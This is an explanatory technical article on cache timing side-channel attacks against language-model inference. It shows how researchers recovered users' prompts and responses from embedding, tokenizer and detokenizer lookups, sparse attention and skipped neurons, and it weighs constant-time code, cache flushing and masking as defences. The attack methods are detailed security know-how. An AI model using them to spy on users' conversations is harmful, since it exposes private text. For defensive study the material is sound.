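# Software defences against cache timing attacks on transformer inference: constant-time code, cache flushing and access-pattern masking

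## How cache timing can reveal what a language model is processing

In a cache timing attack, an attacker learns what another program is doing by measuring how long memory takes to respond. Processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and programs running on the same processor share some of them. When one program reads an address, later reads of that address become faster, and the new copy may push out another program's data. An attacker who times memory reads can therefore work out which addresses another program has used, even though the operating system blocks the attacker from reading their contents. If those addresses depend on confidential data, that data leaks.

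The idea that cache timing can leak information dates from 1992, and cryptographers did most of the early work. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009), in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, extracted a Linux disk encryption key with 65 milliseconds of measurement. Yarom and Falkner (2013), in *Flush+Reload*, recovered an average of 96.7% of a secret key's bits from a neighbouring virtual machine by observing a single operation. Language models became a target much later, when Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, reconstructed input and output text from models running on a desktop PC.

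Programmers have three broad software defences. They can write constant-time code, whose branches, memory addresses and variable-latency instructions do not depend on secret data. They can empty the cache between users, or divide it so that users never share a part. Or they can mask the access pattern, so that the addresses a program reads reveal nothing about the data. How well each defence protects a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, depends on which steps of the computation read memory differently for different text, and on who can observe the cache.

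### Cache levels, lines and sets

A processor that needs some data looks first in its level 1 (L1) cache, then in the larger and slower L2, then in L3, and finally in main memory. L1 and L2 usually belong to a single core, one of the processor's independent execution units, while all the cores share L3. The Intel chip that Yarom and Falkner used has four cores, each with 32 KB of L1 for data and 256 KB of L2, and 6 MB of shared L3.

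A read is a hit if the processor finds the data in a cache and a miss if it has to fetch the data from main memory. On that chip, a timed read took 44 cycles when L1 held the data, while over 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290. Both figures include the overhead of the timing code. An attacker can therefore classify each read as a hit or a miss by setting a threshold between the two, in this case 120 cycles.

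Caches store data in lines, usually of 64 bytes. When a program reads one byte, the processor fetches the whole line, so timing shows which line the program touched but not which byte. Each line of memory can occupy only one small group of places in the cache, called a set. For an address *a* and a cache with *S* sets, the set number is ⌊*a*/64⌋ mod *S*. A 32 KB L1 cache with eight places per set has 64 sets, so addresses 4,096 bytes apart share the same eight places. When all eight are full, a new line evicts an old one.

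### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

In a Flush+Reload attack, the attacker monitors one specific cache line. The attacker evicts the line from every cache level, waits, then reads it again and times the read. A fast read means the victim used the line during the wait, which brought it back into the cache.

The method requires memory that the attacker and victim share. Operating systems routinely share memory to save space, keeping one physical copy of a library or file that several programs have open. The programs cannot alter this copy, but they also share its cache lines. Since the last-level cache serves all cores, the attacker can run on a different core from the victim. The attacker misses an access if the victim reads the line just as the attacker reloads it. A longer wait between reloads reduces such misses but gives a less precise time for each access. The attacker also needs a flush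 instruction, which JavaScript in a web page does not offer (TU Graz lecture slides, 2025).

Prime+Probe does not need shared memory. The attacker fills a cache set with its own data, waits, and then times a second read of that data. A slow read means that other data moved into the set and displaced a line. This is less precise than attacks that use shared memory, because the attacker learns only that the victim used some address belonging to the set. Many addresses share a set, including ones unrelated to the secret.

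Early Prime+Probe attacks mostly ran on the victim's own core, where the L1 cache is small enough to check quickly. To attack L1 while the victim is running, the attacker's program must share a core with the victim's at the same moment. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) makes this possible by letting two threads run on one core. In *Last-level cache side-channel attacks are practical*, Liu, Yarom and colleagues (2015) carried out the attack through the last-level cache, across cores and virtual machines.

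### How table lookups exposed AES keys

AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, is the classic target of cache timing attacks. Fast software versions replace much of its arithmetic with lookups in precomputed tables. Each table has 256 four-byte entries, so a 64-byte cache line holds 16 of them. In the first round, the program reads entry *p* ⊕ *k*, where *p* is a byte of the message, *k* is a byte of the key and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or.

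Suppose *p* is 0 and *k* is 80. The program reads entry 80, which shares a cache line with entries 81 to 95. An attacker who sees that the program accessed that line learns the top four bits of *p* ⊕ *k* and, knowing *p*, the top four bits of *k*. Repeating this for all 16 key bytes gives 64 of the 128 key bits.

Real observations are harder to interpret, because the cipher reads each table 36 times over its first nine rounds and may touch the line for some other reason. Tromer and colleagues therefore looked for lines that stayed untouched. The cipher always touches the predicted line if the attacker's guess about *k* is right, but if the guess is wrong, the other 35 reads all miss that line with probability (1 − 16/256)³⁵, or about 10%. In the ideal case, a few dozen suitable samples are enough to eliminate the wrong guesses. The attacker then recovers the remaining 64 bits from lookups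 in the second round, which mix several key bytes together.

The tables were public, so the attacker learned only from which entries the program read. A language model's software also reads from several tables, and the user's text determines which entries it reads. In one respect, text is an easier target than a random key, because someone who has most of a sentence can often guess the rest.

### One prompt through inference

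A tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. According to Modular's *How does LLM inference work*, GPT-5's tokenizer turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." into ten tokens, beginning 976, 4853, 19705. Many current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which breaks each word into characters, looks up adjacent pairs in a table of permitted merges, joins the highest-priority pair, and repeats until no pair can merge. The letters of the prompt therefore determine which table entries the tokenizer reads.

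The model next uses the embedding table, a matrix *W* with one row of numbers per token in the vocabulary. For token *t*, it reads row *W*[*t*]. If a row has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, it occupies 8 KB, or 128 cache lines. One line can therefore be enough to identify the token, whereas a line in AES left 16 candidates.

The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which compares a token's vector with those of earlier tokens and mixes in a weighted combination of their contents, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation inside these layers as branch-free and dominated by matrix multiplication, in contrast to the tokenizer, which is full of branches and lookups.

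The model finally produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token. A detokenizer looks up that token's number in another table to find the text to display. Meanwhile, the software feeds the token back in through the embedding table, and the model computes the next one.

A language model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel during the prefill phase, then produces output tokens one at a time during the decode phase. An outside observer can tell the two phases apart. Gao and colleagues saw the prompt's embedding reads as a dense burst in scrambled order, then the output's reads at regular intervals and in the correct order.

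On a typical server, roughly speaking, the CPU handles text and the GPU handles vectors. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists tokenizing, scheduling requests and launching each piece of GPU work among the CPU's jobs. The CPU normally handles detokenizing too. *Blink* (2026) notes that in mainstream serving software the CPU takes part in every decoding step, and proposes a design that removes it from that path.

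Two steps are harder to assign to the CPU or GPU. Chung and colleagues count choosing the next token as CPU work, while Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, a guide to a widely used open-source inference server, puts it at the end of the model's forward pass. Where the embedding lookup runs depends on the setting. Mainstream software for running models on a PC does it on the CPU by default, even when a GPU runs the other layers, whereas the confidential servers that Lee and colleagues consider hold the model's weights in GPU memory.

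The cache attacks assume that the tokenizer runs on the CPU, which is still the usual arrangement but not a necessary one. When Lee and colleagues moved their tokenizer to a GPU, it ran 631.7 times slower because byte-pair merging is poorly suited to GPUs. But *TokTier* (2026) reports a GPU tokenizer that processes a million characters in 0.87 milliseconds, almost seven times faster than the best CPU result in the same comparison.

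### The KV cache is a different kind of cache

During attention, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache so that later steps don't have to compute them again. Many servers keep this cache after a request ends and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same text, which is called prefix caching. According to Gordic, vLLM does this by default, in blocks of 16 tokens.

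A KV cache has little in common with a processor cache, and emptying one does not affect the other. The KV cache is a data structure that the serving software controls, usually in GPU memory, and a hit saves the computation for a stretch of prompt. A processor cache is hardware that copies whatever data a program uses, and a hit saves perhaps a tenth of a microsecond.

Prefix caching does not reduce the CPU's tokenization work. Chung and colleagues point out that the server must tokenize a prompt in full before it can check for a match, so in a long conversation it tokenizes the entire history again at every turn, even when over 95% of the tokens then come from the KV cache. Anyone monitoring the tokenizer therefore has another chance to observe the whole conversation at each turn.

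### Three attackers

The first attacker is an unprivileged program on the same machine, such as a desktop app or an editor plug-in with hidden code. Gao and colleagues wrote a spy program that opens the victim's model file read-only, which is enough to share memory with the victim. The program then applies Flush+Reload to the rows of the embedding table, without ever sending the model a prompt.

The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) requires shared access to the tokenizer library's code, but no shared data. Flush+Reload on that code shows when the detokenizer runs, and Prime+Probe on the 64 sets of the L1 cache then roughly indicates which entry it read. The spy has to share a core with the victim through SMT and send the model some prompts beforehand for calibration. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each set corresponds to 2,000 tokens on average,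 so a single observation does little to identify the token. The attacker therefore trains a second language model to turn sequences of observations into plausible sentences, and this model recovered the meaning of many responses.

A malicious host can observe far more. Cloud customers who do not trust the operator can rent a confidential virtual machine, such as one that uses Intel's TDX, whose memory the hardware encrypts. The operator's software cannot read this memory, but it still manages the machine's pages (blocks of memory, usually 4 KB) and shares its caches. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) had the host block access to the pages of interest, so that the virtual machine halted whenever it touched one. Each halt identified the page, and a check of the cache then identified the 64-byte line. They used the resulting trace of the tokenizer's reads to reconstruct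 users' prompts. Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels of this kind. This attacker cannot observe memory inside the GPU package, at least under the assumptions that Lee and colleagues adopt.

A remote attacker using a shared service cannot run code on the server. They can only send prompts and time the replies, especially the time to first token (TTFT), so they learn nothing about individual cache lines or memory pages. Prefix caching can still create a timing difference they can measure, because a prompt that starts with the same text as someone else's recent prompt needs less prefill and may get a faster reply.

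### The equal-length test

Judging a defence against any of these attackers requires separating secret data from public data. Secret data is the text of the prompt and response, and everything the software computes from them, such as token numbers and attention scores. Public data is whatever the defender does not try to hide, which includes the program, the tokenizer's tables, the length of the text and usually the model's weights. The memory trace is the sequence of addresses a program accesses, in as much detail as a given attacker can observe.

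The test is whether any two prompts of equal length produce traces with the same probability distribution, or with distributions so close that no feasible computation can tell them apart. The test compares distributions because some defences randomize their reads, so even the same prompt gives a different trace each time. For the remote user, who cannot see addresses, the test applies to response times instead of traces.

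An ordinary tokenizer can leak information through the cache because the memory addresses it reads depend on the text. For example, "The biopsy was positive" and "The biopsy was negative" have the same number of characters, but the tokenizer looks up different table entries for the last word. A tokenizer that read every entry of its tables at each lookup, and kept only the one it needed, would read the same addresses for both sentences if it made the same number of lookups. If the differing entries are all on the same pages, an attacker who can only distinguish pages may miss a difference that one who can distinguish cache lines would see. A difference in addresses doesn't prove that anyone can recover the text, since noise may hide it, but it does mean that security depends on the noise.

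Two prompts with the same number of bytes can break into different numbers of tokens, so "equal length" needs a precise definition. Lee and colleagues found that the number of lookups a tokenizer makes depends almost entirely on the prompt's byte length, and slightly on its content. A tokenizer that hides every address can therefore still leak information through the number of reads it makes. Equal length means the same number of bytes for the tokenizer and the same number of tokens for the model's layers, which receive only token IDs. Responses must also match in length, because decode runs once for every output token and anyone who can see those steps can count them.

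## Table lookups that expose the text

The tokenizer, the embedding step and the detokenizer each look up a user's text in a table. The ordinary forms of these lookups fail the equal-length test because the software reads only the entries it needs. Researchers have recovered text from all three tables.

### Why reading one row reveals the token

Practical software embeds token *t* by copying row *t* of the embedding table, *E* = *W*[*t*], so the address it reads depends on the token. It could get the same result by taking a list with one entry per vocabulary item, all zeros except for a 1 in position *t*, and multiplying it by *W*. This would read every row of *W* for every token, so the memory trace would be the same for any text. Practical software skips the multiplication because the zeros cancel every row except row *t*.

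If each row again holds 4,096 two-byte values, it spans 8,192 bytes, or 128 cache lines. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the size of Llama 3.2's, the table occupies 128,256 × 8,192 bytes, or about 1.05 GB. Row *t* starts 8,192*t* bytes into the table, so an attacker who sees the victim access a line *d* bytes into it can compute *t* = ⌊*d*/8,192⌋. The attacker only has to watch one of the row's 128 lines to do this.

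The main difficulty for an attacker is checking the table as fast as the model generates tokens. Checking one cache line in every row takes 128,256 timed reads. At about 300 cycles per read from main memory, a full sweep takes 38 million cycles, or roughly 10 milliseconds on a 4 GHz core. A small model on a desktop GPU can generate a token in about the same time, and other data may push a row out of the cache before the attacker returns to it. An attacker can reduce the sweep time by using several threads or watching only some of the tokens.

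### Whole conversations from the embedding table

Gao and colleagues split the vocabulary among 15 threads. Their victim was a desktop PC with an Intel Core i9-13900K and an Nvidia RTX 3060, running five models of about 3 to 10 billion parameters in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. A processor feature that wasn't designed as a defence nearly stopped the attack. Recent Intel chips load data in advance when they detect a program working through a list of addresses, and this loaded almost every row the spy was watching, causing 5.6 million false hits per second. The researchers solved this by changing how the spy stored its list.

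The remaining trace still had missing tokens and random extra ones, so the attack used two fine-tuned language models to repair it. The first model used timing to reconstruct the response. Decoding produces tokens at regular intervals, so a hit at an irregular time is probably false, and an unusually long gap suggests a missing token. The second model put the prompt's tokens in order, using the recovered response as context. Both models learned from simulated traces, so the attacker didn't need to collect training data on the victim's machine.

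Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, the average character-level similarity between recovered and original text was 94.8% for outputs and 82.7% for inputs. Cosine similarity, which compares the meanings of two texts using vectors from another model, averaged 98.7% for outputs and 98.0% for inputs.

Simply joining the detected tokens, without the first repair model, lowered the output's character-level similarity by only about 10 percentage points, so most of the recovered text came directly from the cache.

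The input figures are harder to interpret. The prompt's tokens are recovered in scrambled order, and *n* tokens have up to *n*! possible orders. On a dataset whose prompts averaged 180 to 209 tokens, character-level similarity fell to between 32% and 34%. Cosine similarity stayed above 92%, but the question can often be inferred from the response. When Gao and colleagues gave the second model only the recovered response, without the prompt's cache readings, cosine similarity was still 91.5%, compared with 96.9% with both. Character-level similarity fell further, from 76.2% to 55.2%, so it is the better guide to what the cache itself leaked about the prompt.

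The attack worked on Windows as well as Linux, and storing the embedding table at lower precision made little difference. In a smaller test with 20 samples, the researchers tried ten programs for running models, each at its default settings. All ten leaked when the model ran on the CPU, and nine leaked when it used the GPU. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which did the embedding lookup on the GPU, so the lookup didn't go through the CPU's caches.

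### A few hundred tokens at a time

Adiletta and Sunar (*Spill The Beans*, 2025) also applied Flush+Reload to embedding rows in llama.cpp, but they watched only a few hundred tokens at a time. They ran the spy process on a core next to the victim's, on a machine with an Intel server processor and an Nvidia GPU. A list of about 200 tokens worked best. A longer list covers more of the language, but more rows drop out of the cache before the spy checks them again. Every 100 microseconds of extra work after a hit also made the spy miss roughly 5% of the tokens.

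For English text, they built their list from the 1,000 most frequent words in a collection of film dialogue, then gave Llama 3.1 8B questions from Quora. They recovered up to 40% of the response's tokens from a single run. This figure probably overstates the damage to privacy, because the most common words in English are articles, conjunctions and prepositions, which reveal little about the subject.

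API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services, were an easier target. The keys tested were strings of random hexadecimal digits, which a tokenizer splits into tokens from a fairly small pool. The 250 most common tokens covered 86.3% of a key on average, but covered a whole key only 1.4% of the time. A single run recovered 80–90% of a key. To recover all of it, the attacker had to rotate the list while the user and model repeated the key, which took 18 interactions with a list of 200 tokens or nine with a list of 400.

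Adiletta and Sunar were unsure why a program on the CPU could see these lookups when the model ran on the GPU. They suspected an Nvidia feature that keeps CPU and GPU copies of data synchronized. Gao and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that llama.cpp does the embedding lookup on the CPU by default. If synchronized memory were the cause, moving the lookup to the GPU might not hide it.

### How a tokenizer's lookups spell out the prompt

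A tokenizer looks up a string in its vocabulary to get the string's number, so it cannot use that number to go straight to the right row. Many tokenizers use a hash map instead. A hash function turns the string into a bucket number, and the tokenizer reads through that bucket's short list of entries until it finds a match or reaches the end.

Hornetz and colleagues illustrate this with the word "Hello". The hash function maps it to bucket 2,813, where the first entry is "PAINT". The tokenizer reads that entry, finds that it doesn't match, reads the next one, which is "Hello", and stops. Someone who can see which entries the tokenizer reads knows that the last one is usually the string it was looking up.

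In one attack, a malicious host watches a confidential virtual machine running llama.cpp. With Llama 3.2's vocabulary, the tokenizer's hash table entries fill 2,175 pages, or about 59 tokens per page. Knowing which page was read leaves dozens of candidate tokens, while knowing the cache line usually leaves one or two. If two entries share a line, the entries read earlier in the same lookup can show which one was read, because the hash function is public and each bucket has its own list. The host also tracks a page that the tokenizer accesses after every lookup, which shows where one lookup ends and the next begins.

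The host still has to turn this stream of strings into a prompt. Byte-pair encoding tests many merges before it produces the final tokens. For the word "reverse", the tokenizer looks up "re", "ev", "ve", "er", "rs" and "se", then longer pieces such as "rev" and "verse", and finally the whole word. Neighbouring pairs overlap by a letter, so an observer who follows the merges can already reconstruct the word.

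Failed lookups add some false matches to the trace, because when a string isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer reads to the end of the bucket's list and the host mistakes the last entry for a match. But when no more merges are possible, the tokenizer looks up each finished piece, in prompt order, to get its number. These lookups all succeed, so the trace also contains a clean copy of the text. Hornetz and colleagues used a small commercial language model to find this copy among the false matches.

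The test used 500 one-sentence questions, each observed only once. With Llama 3.2, the recovered text had an average character-level similarity of 91.5% to the original, and the attack recovered 287 of the 500 prompts perfectly. With Gemma 3, similarity averaged 94.2% and 316 prompts were perfect. Tokenizing a question during the attack took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 with Gemma 3, so a user would hardly notice.

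A second experiment gives stronger evidence, because a language model can't guess a credit card number from context. The researchers sent the victim 500 invented customer profiles and searched the raw trace, without using a language model to clean it up. The card number, expiry date and security code all appeared correctly in 79.2% of cases with Llama 3.2 and 93.6% with Gemma 3.

Before the attack, the host has to find out which physical pages hold which vocabulary entries by submitting its own prompts and watching which pages the tokenizer accesses. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2, and the host would have to repeat it whenever the victim restarted the program. Both experiments assumed that this step had succeeded, used a virtual machine with a single processor core, and ran the model on the CPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue that the attack would work just as well with the model on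 a GPU, since the tokenizer would still run on the CPU. They didn't test this, but the attack doesn't depend on where the model runs.

This version of the attack does, however, require a public vocabulary. It would not work on a model trained with a private one, but most confidential models are adapted from public models and keep the same tokenizer.

### Reading responses from the detokenizer

The detokenizer already has the token's number, so in llama.cpp it can go straight to the right place in an array. The Prime+Probe attack by Weiss and colleagues roughly reveals which L1 cache set this lookup touches. If each entry takes up *b* bytes and the array starts at a page boundary, the entry for token *t* begins in cache set

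*c* = ⌊(*tb* mod 4,096)/64⌋.

Suppose entries are 40 bytes long, the size Hornetz and colleagues give for an array in llama.cpp. Token 1,000 starts 40,000 bytes into the array. Dividing 40,000 by 4,096 leaves a remainder of 3,136, and 3,136/64 is 49, so the lookup touches set 49. The lookups for token 1,512 and every other token whose number differs from 1,000 by a multiple of 512 touch the same set. Hugging Face's tokenizer library arranges its table differently, but the layout stays fixed while the program runs, so each token still leaves a consistent pattern.

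The pattern is faint, and a classifier that Weiss and colleagues trained to name the token from a single observation was right less than 1% of the time. They therefore sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar patterns, gave each group a symbol, and trained their language model on strings of these symbols. The success rate fell almost to zero when they put every token in the same group, which removed all the information the cache had provided. This suggests that the model was not just inventing plausible text.

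In most of the tests, 50 recorded observations of each token stood in for live observations of existing text. The table gives the success rates for the first 32 tokens of general chat responses in llama.cpp, along with the results of a live test on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded observations, 8th-generation Intel laptop | 57.5% | 39.7% |
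| Recorded observations, 11th-generation Intel desktop | 61.6% | 44.5% |
| Recorded observations, 13th-generation Intel laptop | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| Live OpenClaw agent | 30.12% | Not tested |

Llama 3 is harder to attack because its vocabulary is four times larger, so more tokens share each set. The newer processor loads more data in advance, which disturbs the measurements. OpenClaw is the most realistic test, and the attack's success rate there was about half the 61.55% that the researchers got from recorded observations in the matching setup. They attribute the drop to irregular timing and imperfect alignment with the detokenizer.

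The criterion for success was also loose. A language model judged each reconstruction and was told to accept a match in topic, intent, structure or style. It accepted one that turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi, presumably because the rest of the sentence still mentioned fatigue and sleep problems. Success rates for full responses were higher, reaching 87.4% for general chat and 92.9% for medical answers, but in every setup fewer than 1% matched the original exactly.

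Exact matches were more common at the start of a response. In the best cases, the attack recovered the first 32 tokens perfectly for 18% of general chat responses and 36% of medical ones. Some of the medical matches may have been easier to get because answers in that dataset often open with a stock greeting.

### What each attacker needs

| Attack | Table | Access | Preparation on the victim's system | Text recovered |
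|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Embedding | Program on the same machine; shared model file; lookup on the CPU | None | Prompts and responses, with prompts scrambled |
| Adiletta and Sunar | Embedding | Program on the same machine; shared model file | None, but the attacker must choose which tokens to watch | Parts of responses |
| Hornetz and colleagues | Tokenizer | Control of the host | About six hours, repeated after each restart | Prompts, in order |
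| Weiss and colleagues | Detokenizer | Program on the same core; shared library code | At least 250 prompts for good results, repeated after each restart | Approximate responses |

Weiss and colleagues present their attack as the most widely applicable because it works with any model architecture and needs no shared model data. An attack on expert routing, for example, works only on a mixture-of-experts model. But their attack needs SMT and calibration prompts, which limits where it can be used. On recent Intel chips that mix two types of core, only the faster type supports SMT. The embedding attack by Gao and colleagues needs neither SMT nor calibration prompts, and it recovers responses much more accurately. A program that can open the model file is therefore the greater danger on a PC where llama.cpp runs with its default settings.

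The host's attack on the tokenizer is the hardest to compare with the others because few attackers control a cloud server, but those who do can pause the victim at each memory page instead of having to measure it while it runs.

### Moving the embedding table to the GPU

The failed attack on Transformers suggests that doing the embedding lookup on the GPU would be an easy fix. Weiss and colleagues say that this already happens whenever the whole model fits in GPU memory. But Gao and colleagues found that nine of the ten programs they tested leaked through the CPU's caches even when a GPU was in use. Anyone relying on this protection would have to check where their software does the lookup.

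Moving the lookup to the GPU works best with a separate graphics card, because it has its own memory and caches. On Apple's M1 chip, the CPU and GPU share a large cache. In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) used Prime+Probe from an ordinary CPU program to observe what the GPU was reading. They recovered up to 94.8% of keywords in prompts and up to 88.9% of responses. They tested two models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, which are small by current standards, so it's unclear how well the method would work on larger ones. Even with a separate card, an attacker who can run code on the GPU might be able to attack its caches.

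A more basic problem is that the other two tables stay on the CPU. As long as the tokenizer and detokenizer run there, their table lookups leak the prompt and the response, respectively.

Gao and colleagues could not attack Hugging Face's Transformers when it ran on a GPU. But Transformers uses Hugging Face's tokenizer library, and Weiss and colleagues attacked that library's detokenizer almost as successfully as llama.cpp's. With Phi-3-mini, their success rates on the first 32 tokens of general chat responses were 59% on the laptop and 55% on the desktop, compared with 58% and 62% for llama.cpp.

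A malicious host could probably do better. Hornetz and colleagues point out that llama.cpp's 40-byte entries straddle 64-byte cache lines in different ways, so a host that saw exactly which lines the detokenizer accessed could, under ideal conditions, identify each output token uniquely. They have not tried this.

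## Whether attention and expert routing depend on the data

The tokenizer, embedding step and detokenizer leak because the text determines which memory addresses they read. In standard attention, by contrast, the addresses depend only on the number of tokens and where the software stored them, because the model compares each token with every permitted earlier token, relevant or not.

Several techniques for speeding up models make memory reads depend on the text because they skip computation that is unnecessary for that text. Researchers have recovered text from sparse attention, skipped neurons in the feed-forward step, and expert routing.

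### Three tokens through dense attention

Besides the key and value that go into the KV cache, the model computes a query for each token. Stacking these vectors, each with *d* numbers, for all *L* tokens gives three matrices, *Q*, *K* and *V*. *FLAMIA* (2026), which proposes a faster way to compute attention on Nvidia GPUs, writes the computation as

*S* = *QK*ᵀ/√*d*, *P* = softmax(*S*), *O* = *PV*.

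The matrix *S* holds a score for each pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each row of *O* is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Language models also apply a mask so that a token's output doesn't depend on later tokens.

In the prompt "Tests were negative", with one token per word, the third token's scores against the three keys might be 2.0, 0.1 and 1.0. Softmax gives weights of 0.66, 0.10 and 0.24, so the output is 0.66*v*₁ + 0.10*v*₂ + 0.24*v*₃. If "Tests were positive" gave scores of 0.1, 2.0 and 1.0, the first two weights would swap and the output would be different.

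The program makes the same reads for both prompts. A key with 128 two-byte numbers takes up 256 bytes, or four cache lines. If the keys start at address *A*, the program reads them at *A*, *A* + 256 and *A* + 512, then reads the three value vectors in the same way. Even if a value vector's weight were 0.0001, the program would still read the vector and multiply it by that weight.

The values computed in dense attention therefore depend on the data, but the memory addresses and branches do not. *TENNOR* (2026), a paper on a system for private neural network computation, also requires loop bounds to be independent of secret data. The loop bound in dense attention is the number of tokens, which is public under the equal-length test. Basic dense attention passes the test unless an arithmetic instruction takes longer for certain numbers.

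The memory addresses of the keys can vary between requests, because servers put blocks of the KV cache wherever they have free memory. This placement depends on what else the server is doing and not on the words in the prompt, except when prefix caching reuses a block from an earlier prompt.

### A conditional step in FlashAttention-4

At least one current version of attention code contains a data-dependent branch that does not appear in the formula. FlashAttention, a widely used family of GPU programs for attention, processes the keys in batches called tiles so that the intermediate results fit in fast on-chip memory. To keep the exponentials in softmax from overflowing, it subtracts the largest score so far, *m*, from each score. If a new tile raises the maximum to *m*′, it must multiply its earlier partial results by *e*^(*m* − *m*′).

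If the maximum stays the same, this factor is 1 and the multiplication changes nothing. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4 skips the rescaling in this case, while standard FlashAttention rescales for every tile. FlashAttention-4's running time can therefore depend slightly on the order in which high scores appear.

Conditional rescaling leaks much less than a table lookup. The program reads every key and value whether or not it rescales, so an attacker could learn at most which tiles raised the maximum. A three-token prompt fits in one tile, so there are no earlier results to rescale. There appears to be no published attack on this step, but the possibility of a leak means that the attention formula alone can't show that a particular program is constant-time.

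### Attention that reads only the best block

The computation needed for dense attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so many systems for long prompts use sparse attention. Some forms of sparse attention choose which positions to read without regard to the text. A sliding window, for instance, reads only the most recent tokens, and their positions are the same for any two prompts of equal length.

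Content-selected sparse attention, by contrast, reads memory addresses that depend on the prompt's content. Suppose the program from the earlier example treats each token as a block and reads only the block with the highest score. For "Tests were negative", the third token's scores are 2.0, 0.1 and 1.0, so the program reads the value vector at the start of the array. For "Tests were positive", it reads the vector 256 bytes into the array. The prompts have equal length but produce different traces, so the program fails the test.

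Practical systems choose the blocks without computing every score exactly, since doing so would cancel the savings. They may compare the query with a short summary of each block, use signals from the model's activations, or train a small model to predict which tokens matter. The selection step may read the same addresses for any text, but the reads that follow depend on what it selects.

*SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) used these reads to recover information from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The spy was an ordinary program sharing an Nvidia L20 GPU with the victim. The victim began every request with the same public instructions, followed by a private question. The spy watched which parts of the instructions the model read while it processed the question. In a medical prompt of about 2,000 tokens, for example, the model read different parts of the instructions for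 a question about asthma than for one about obesity.

During prefill, the spy filled parts of the GPU's L2 cache with its own data and measured how much the victim displaced, to count roughly how often each memory page was read. During decoding, it used the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent virtual-to-physical address translations. Slow reloads showed which pages the victim had used for each output token.

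Each page held the keys and values of several tokens, so the researchers estimated which tokens within it the model had selected. With Llama 3 8B and block scoring, a classifier using only the page readings was right 66.5% of the time when identifying which of 60 illnesses a question mentioned. Using the estimated tokens raised this to 88.4%, and perfect knowledge of the selected tokens would have raised it to 92.1%.

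Across all tests, the attack identified attributes of the private question, such as an illness or a legal topic, 90.9% of the time and recovered 87.3% of response tokens. It chose those tokens from a fixed list built from earlier responses to the same kind of task, so it couldn't recover words outside that list. The results probably overstate how well the attack would work on unrestricted conversations.

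SparLeak appears to be the first cache attack to recover text from attention's memory reads, and there appears to be no equivalent for dense attention. In May 2026, the survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* reported that nobody had systematically studied side channels from attention patterns or KV cache access in trusted hardware. SparLeak came out four months later, but its victim ran on an ordinary shared GPU, so it does not address that gap.

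Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that replaces some of the selected tokens with random ones. With Llama 3 8B, replacing 30% reduced the attack's average success rate from 90.1% to 72.7%. But the model's score on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with reference answers, fell by two thirds, from 0.48 to 0.16.

### Deleted KV entries, early exit and speculative decoding

Some systems save memory by deleting the keys and values of tokens that have received little attention. What this reveals depends on how the software stores the remaining entries. If it leaves them in place, later reads skip the deleted positions, much as in sparse attention. If it keeps a fixed number of slots and writes each new entry to the slot it just freed, every later step reads all the slots, but the write address depends on the text. No published attack seems to target this kind of deletion specifically.

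With early exit, a model stops after an intermediate layer if its confidence in the next token is already high enough. The text therefore affects a loop bound, the number of layers run, which might be 12 for an easy token and 24 for a hard one. *Speedbumps* (2026) cites an attack, DeepSloth, that exploits this dependence by using crafted inputs to delay the exits.

An experiment in *GATEBLEED* (2025) suggests that such differences are easy to detect. The attack exploits the way Intel processors power down their matrix-multiplication unit. In a small test model, it identified with 100% accuracy which of two subnetworks had run when one had 24 layers and the other had 16 or fewer. The experiment tested expert routing, but most mixture-of-experts models use experts of equal size, so the result may be more relevant to early exit than to those models.

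In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and a large model checks them all at once. With four guesses, one pass of the large model can produce five tokens if it accepts them all, but only one if the first guess is wrong. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) found that the pattern of right and wrong guesses depends on the user's input, and that someone watching the network can infer that pattern from packet sizes. This attack doesn't use a processor cache, so hiding memory addresses would not stop it.

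### Skipped neurons in the feed-forward step

A feed-forward step expands a token's vector into thousands of numbers, called neurons, and applies an activation function to each one. It then multiplies each neuron by its own set of weights and adds up the results. Some activation functions set many neurons to exactly zero. These neurons add nothing to the sum, so some software doesn't read their weights.

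*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on PowerInfer, a program for running models on PCs. A malicious host watches a confidential virtual machine that runs the model on a CPU. In Llama 2 7B, the weights for one neuron take up 8 KB, or two memory pages, so the host can block access to either page to learn whether the program uses that neuron.

The host only has to watch a few neurons in the first layer, where activations still closely reflect the current token. Fifteen neurons have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible on–off patterns, slightly more than the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. In practice, some tokens share a pattern, so the researchers chose the most informative neurons and watched up to 100. To identify each token, they ran their own copy of the model on the text recovered so far and chose the most probable next token that matched the observed pattern.

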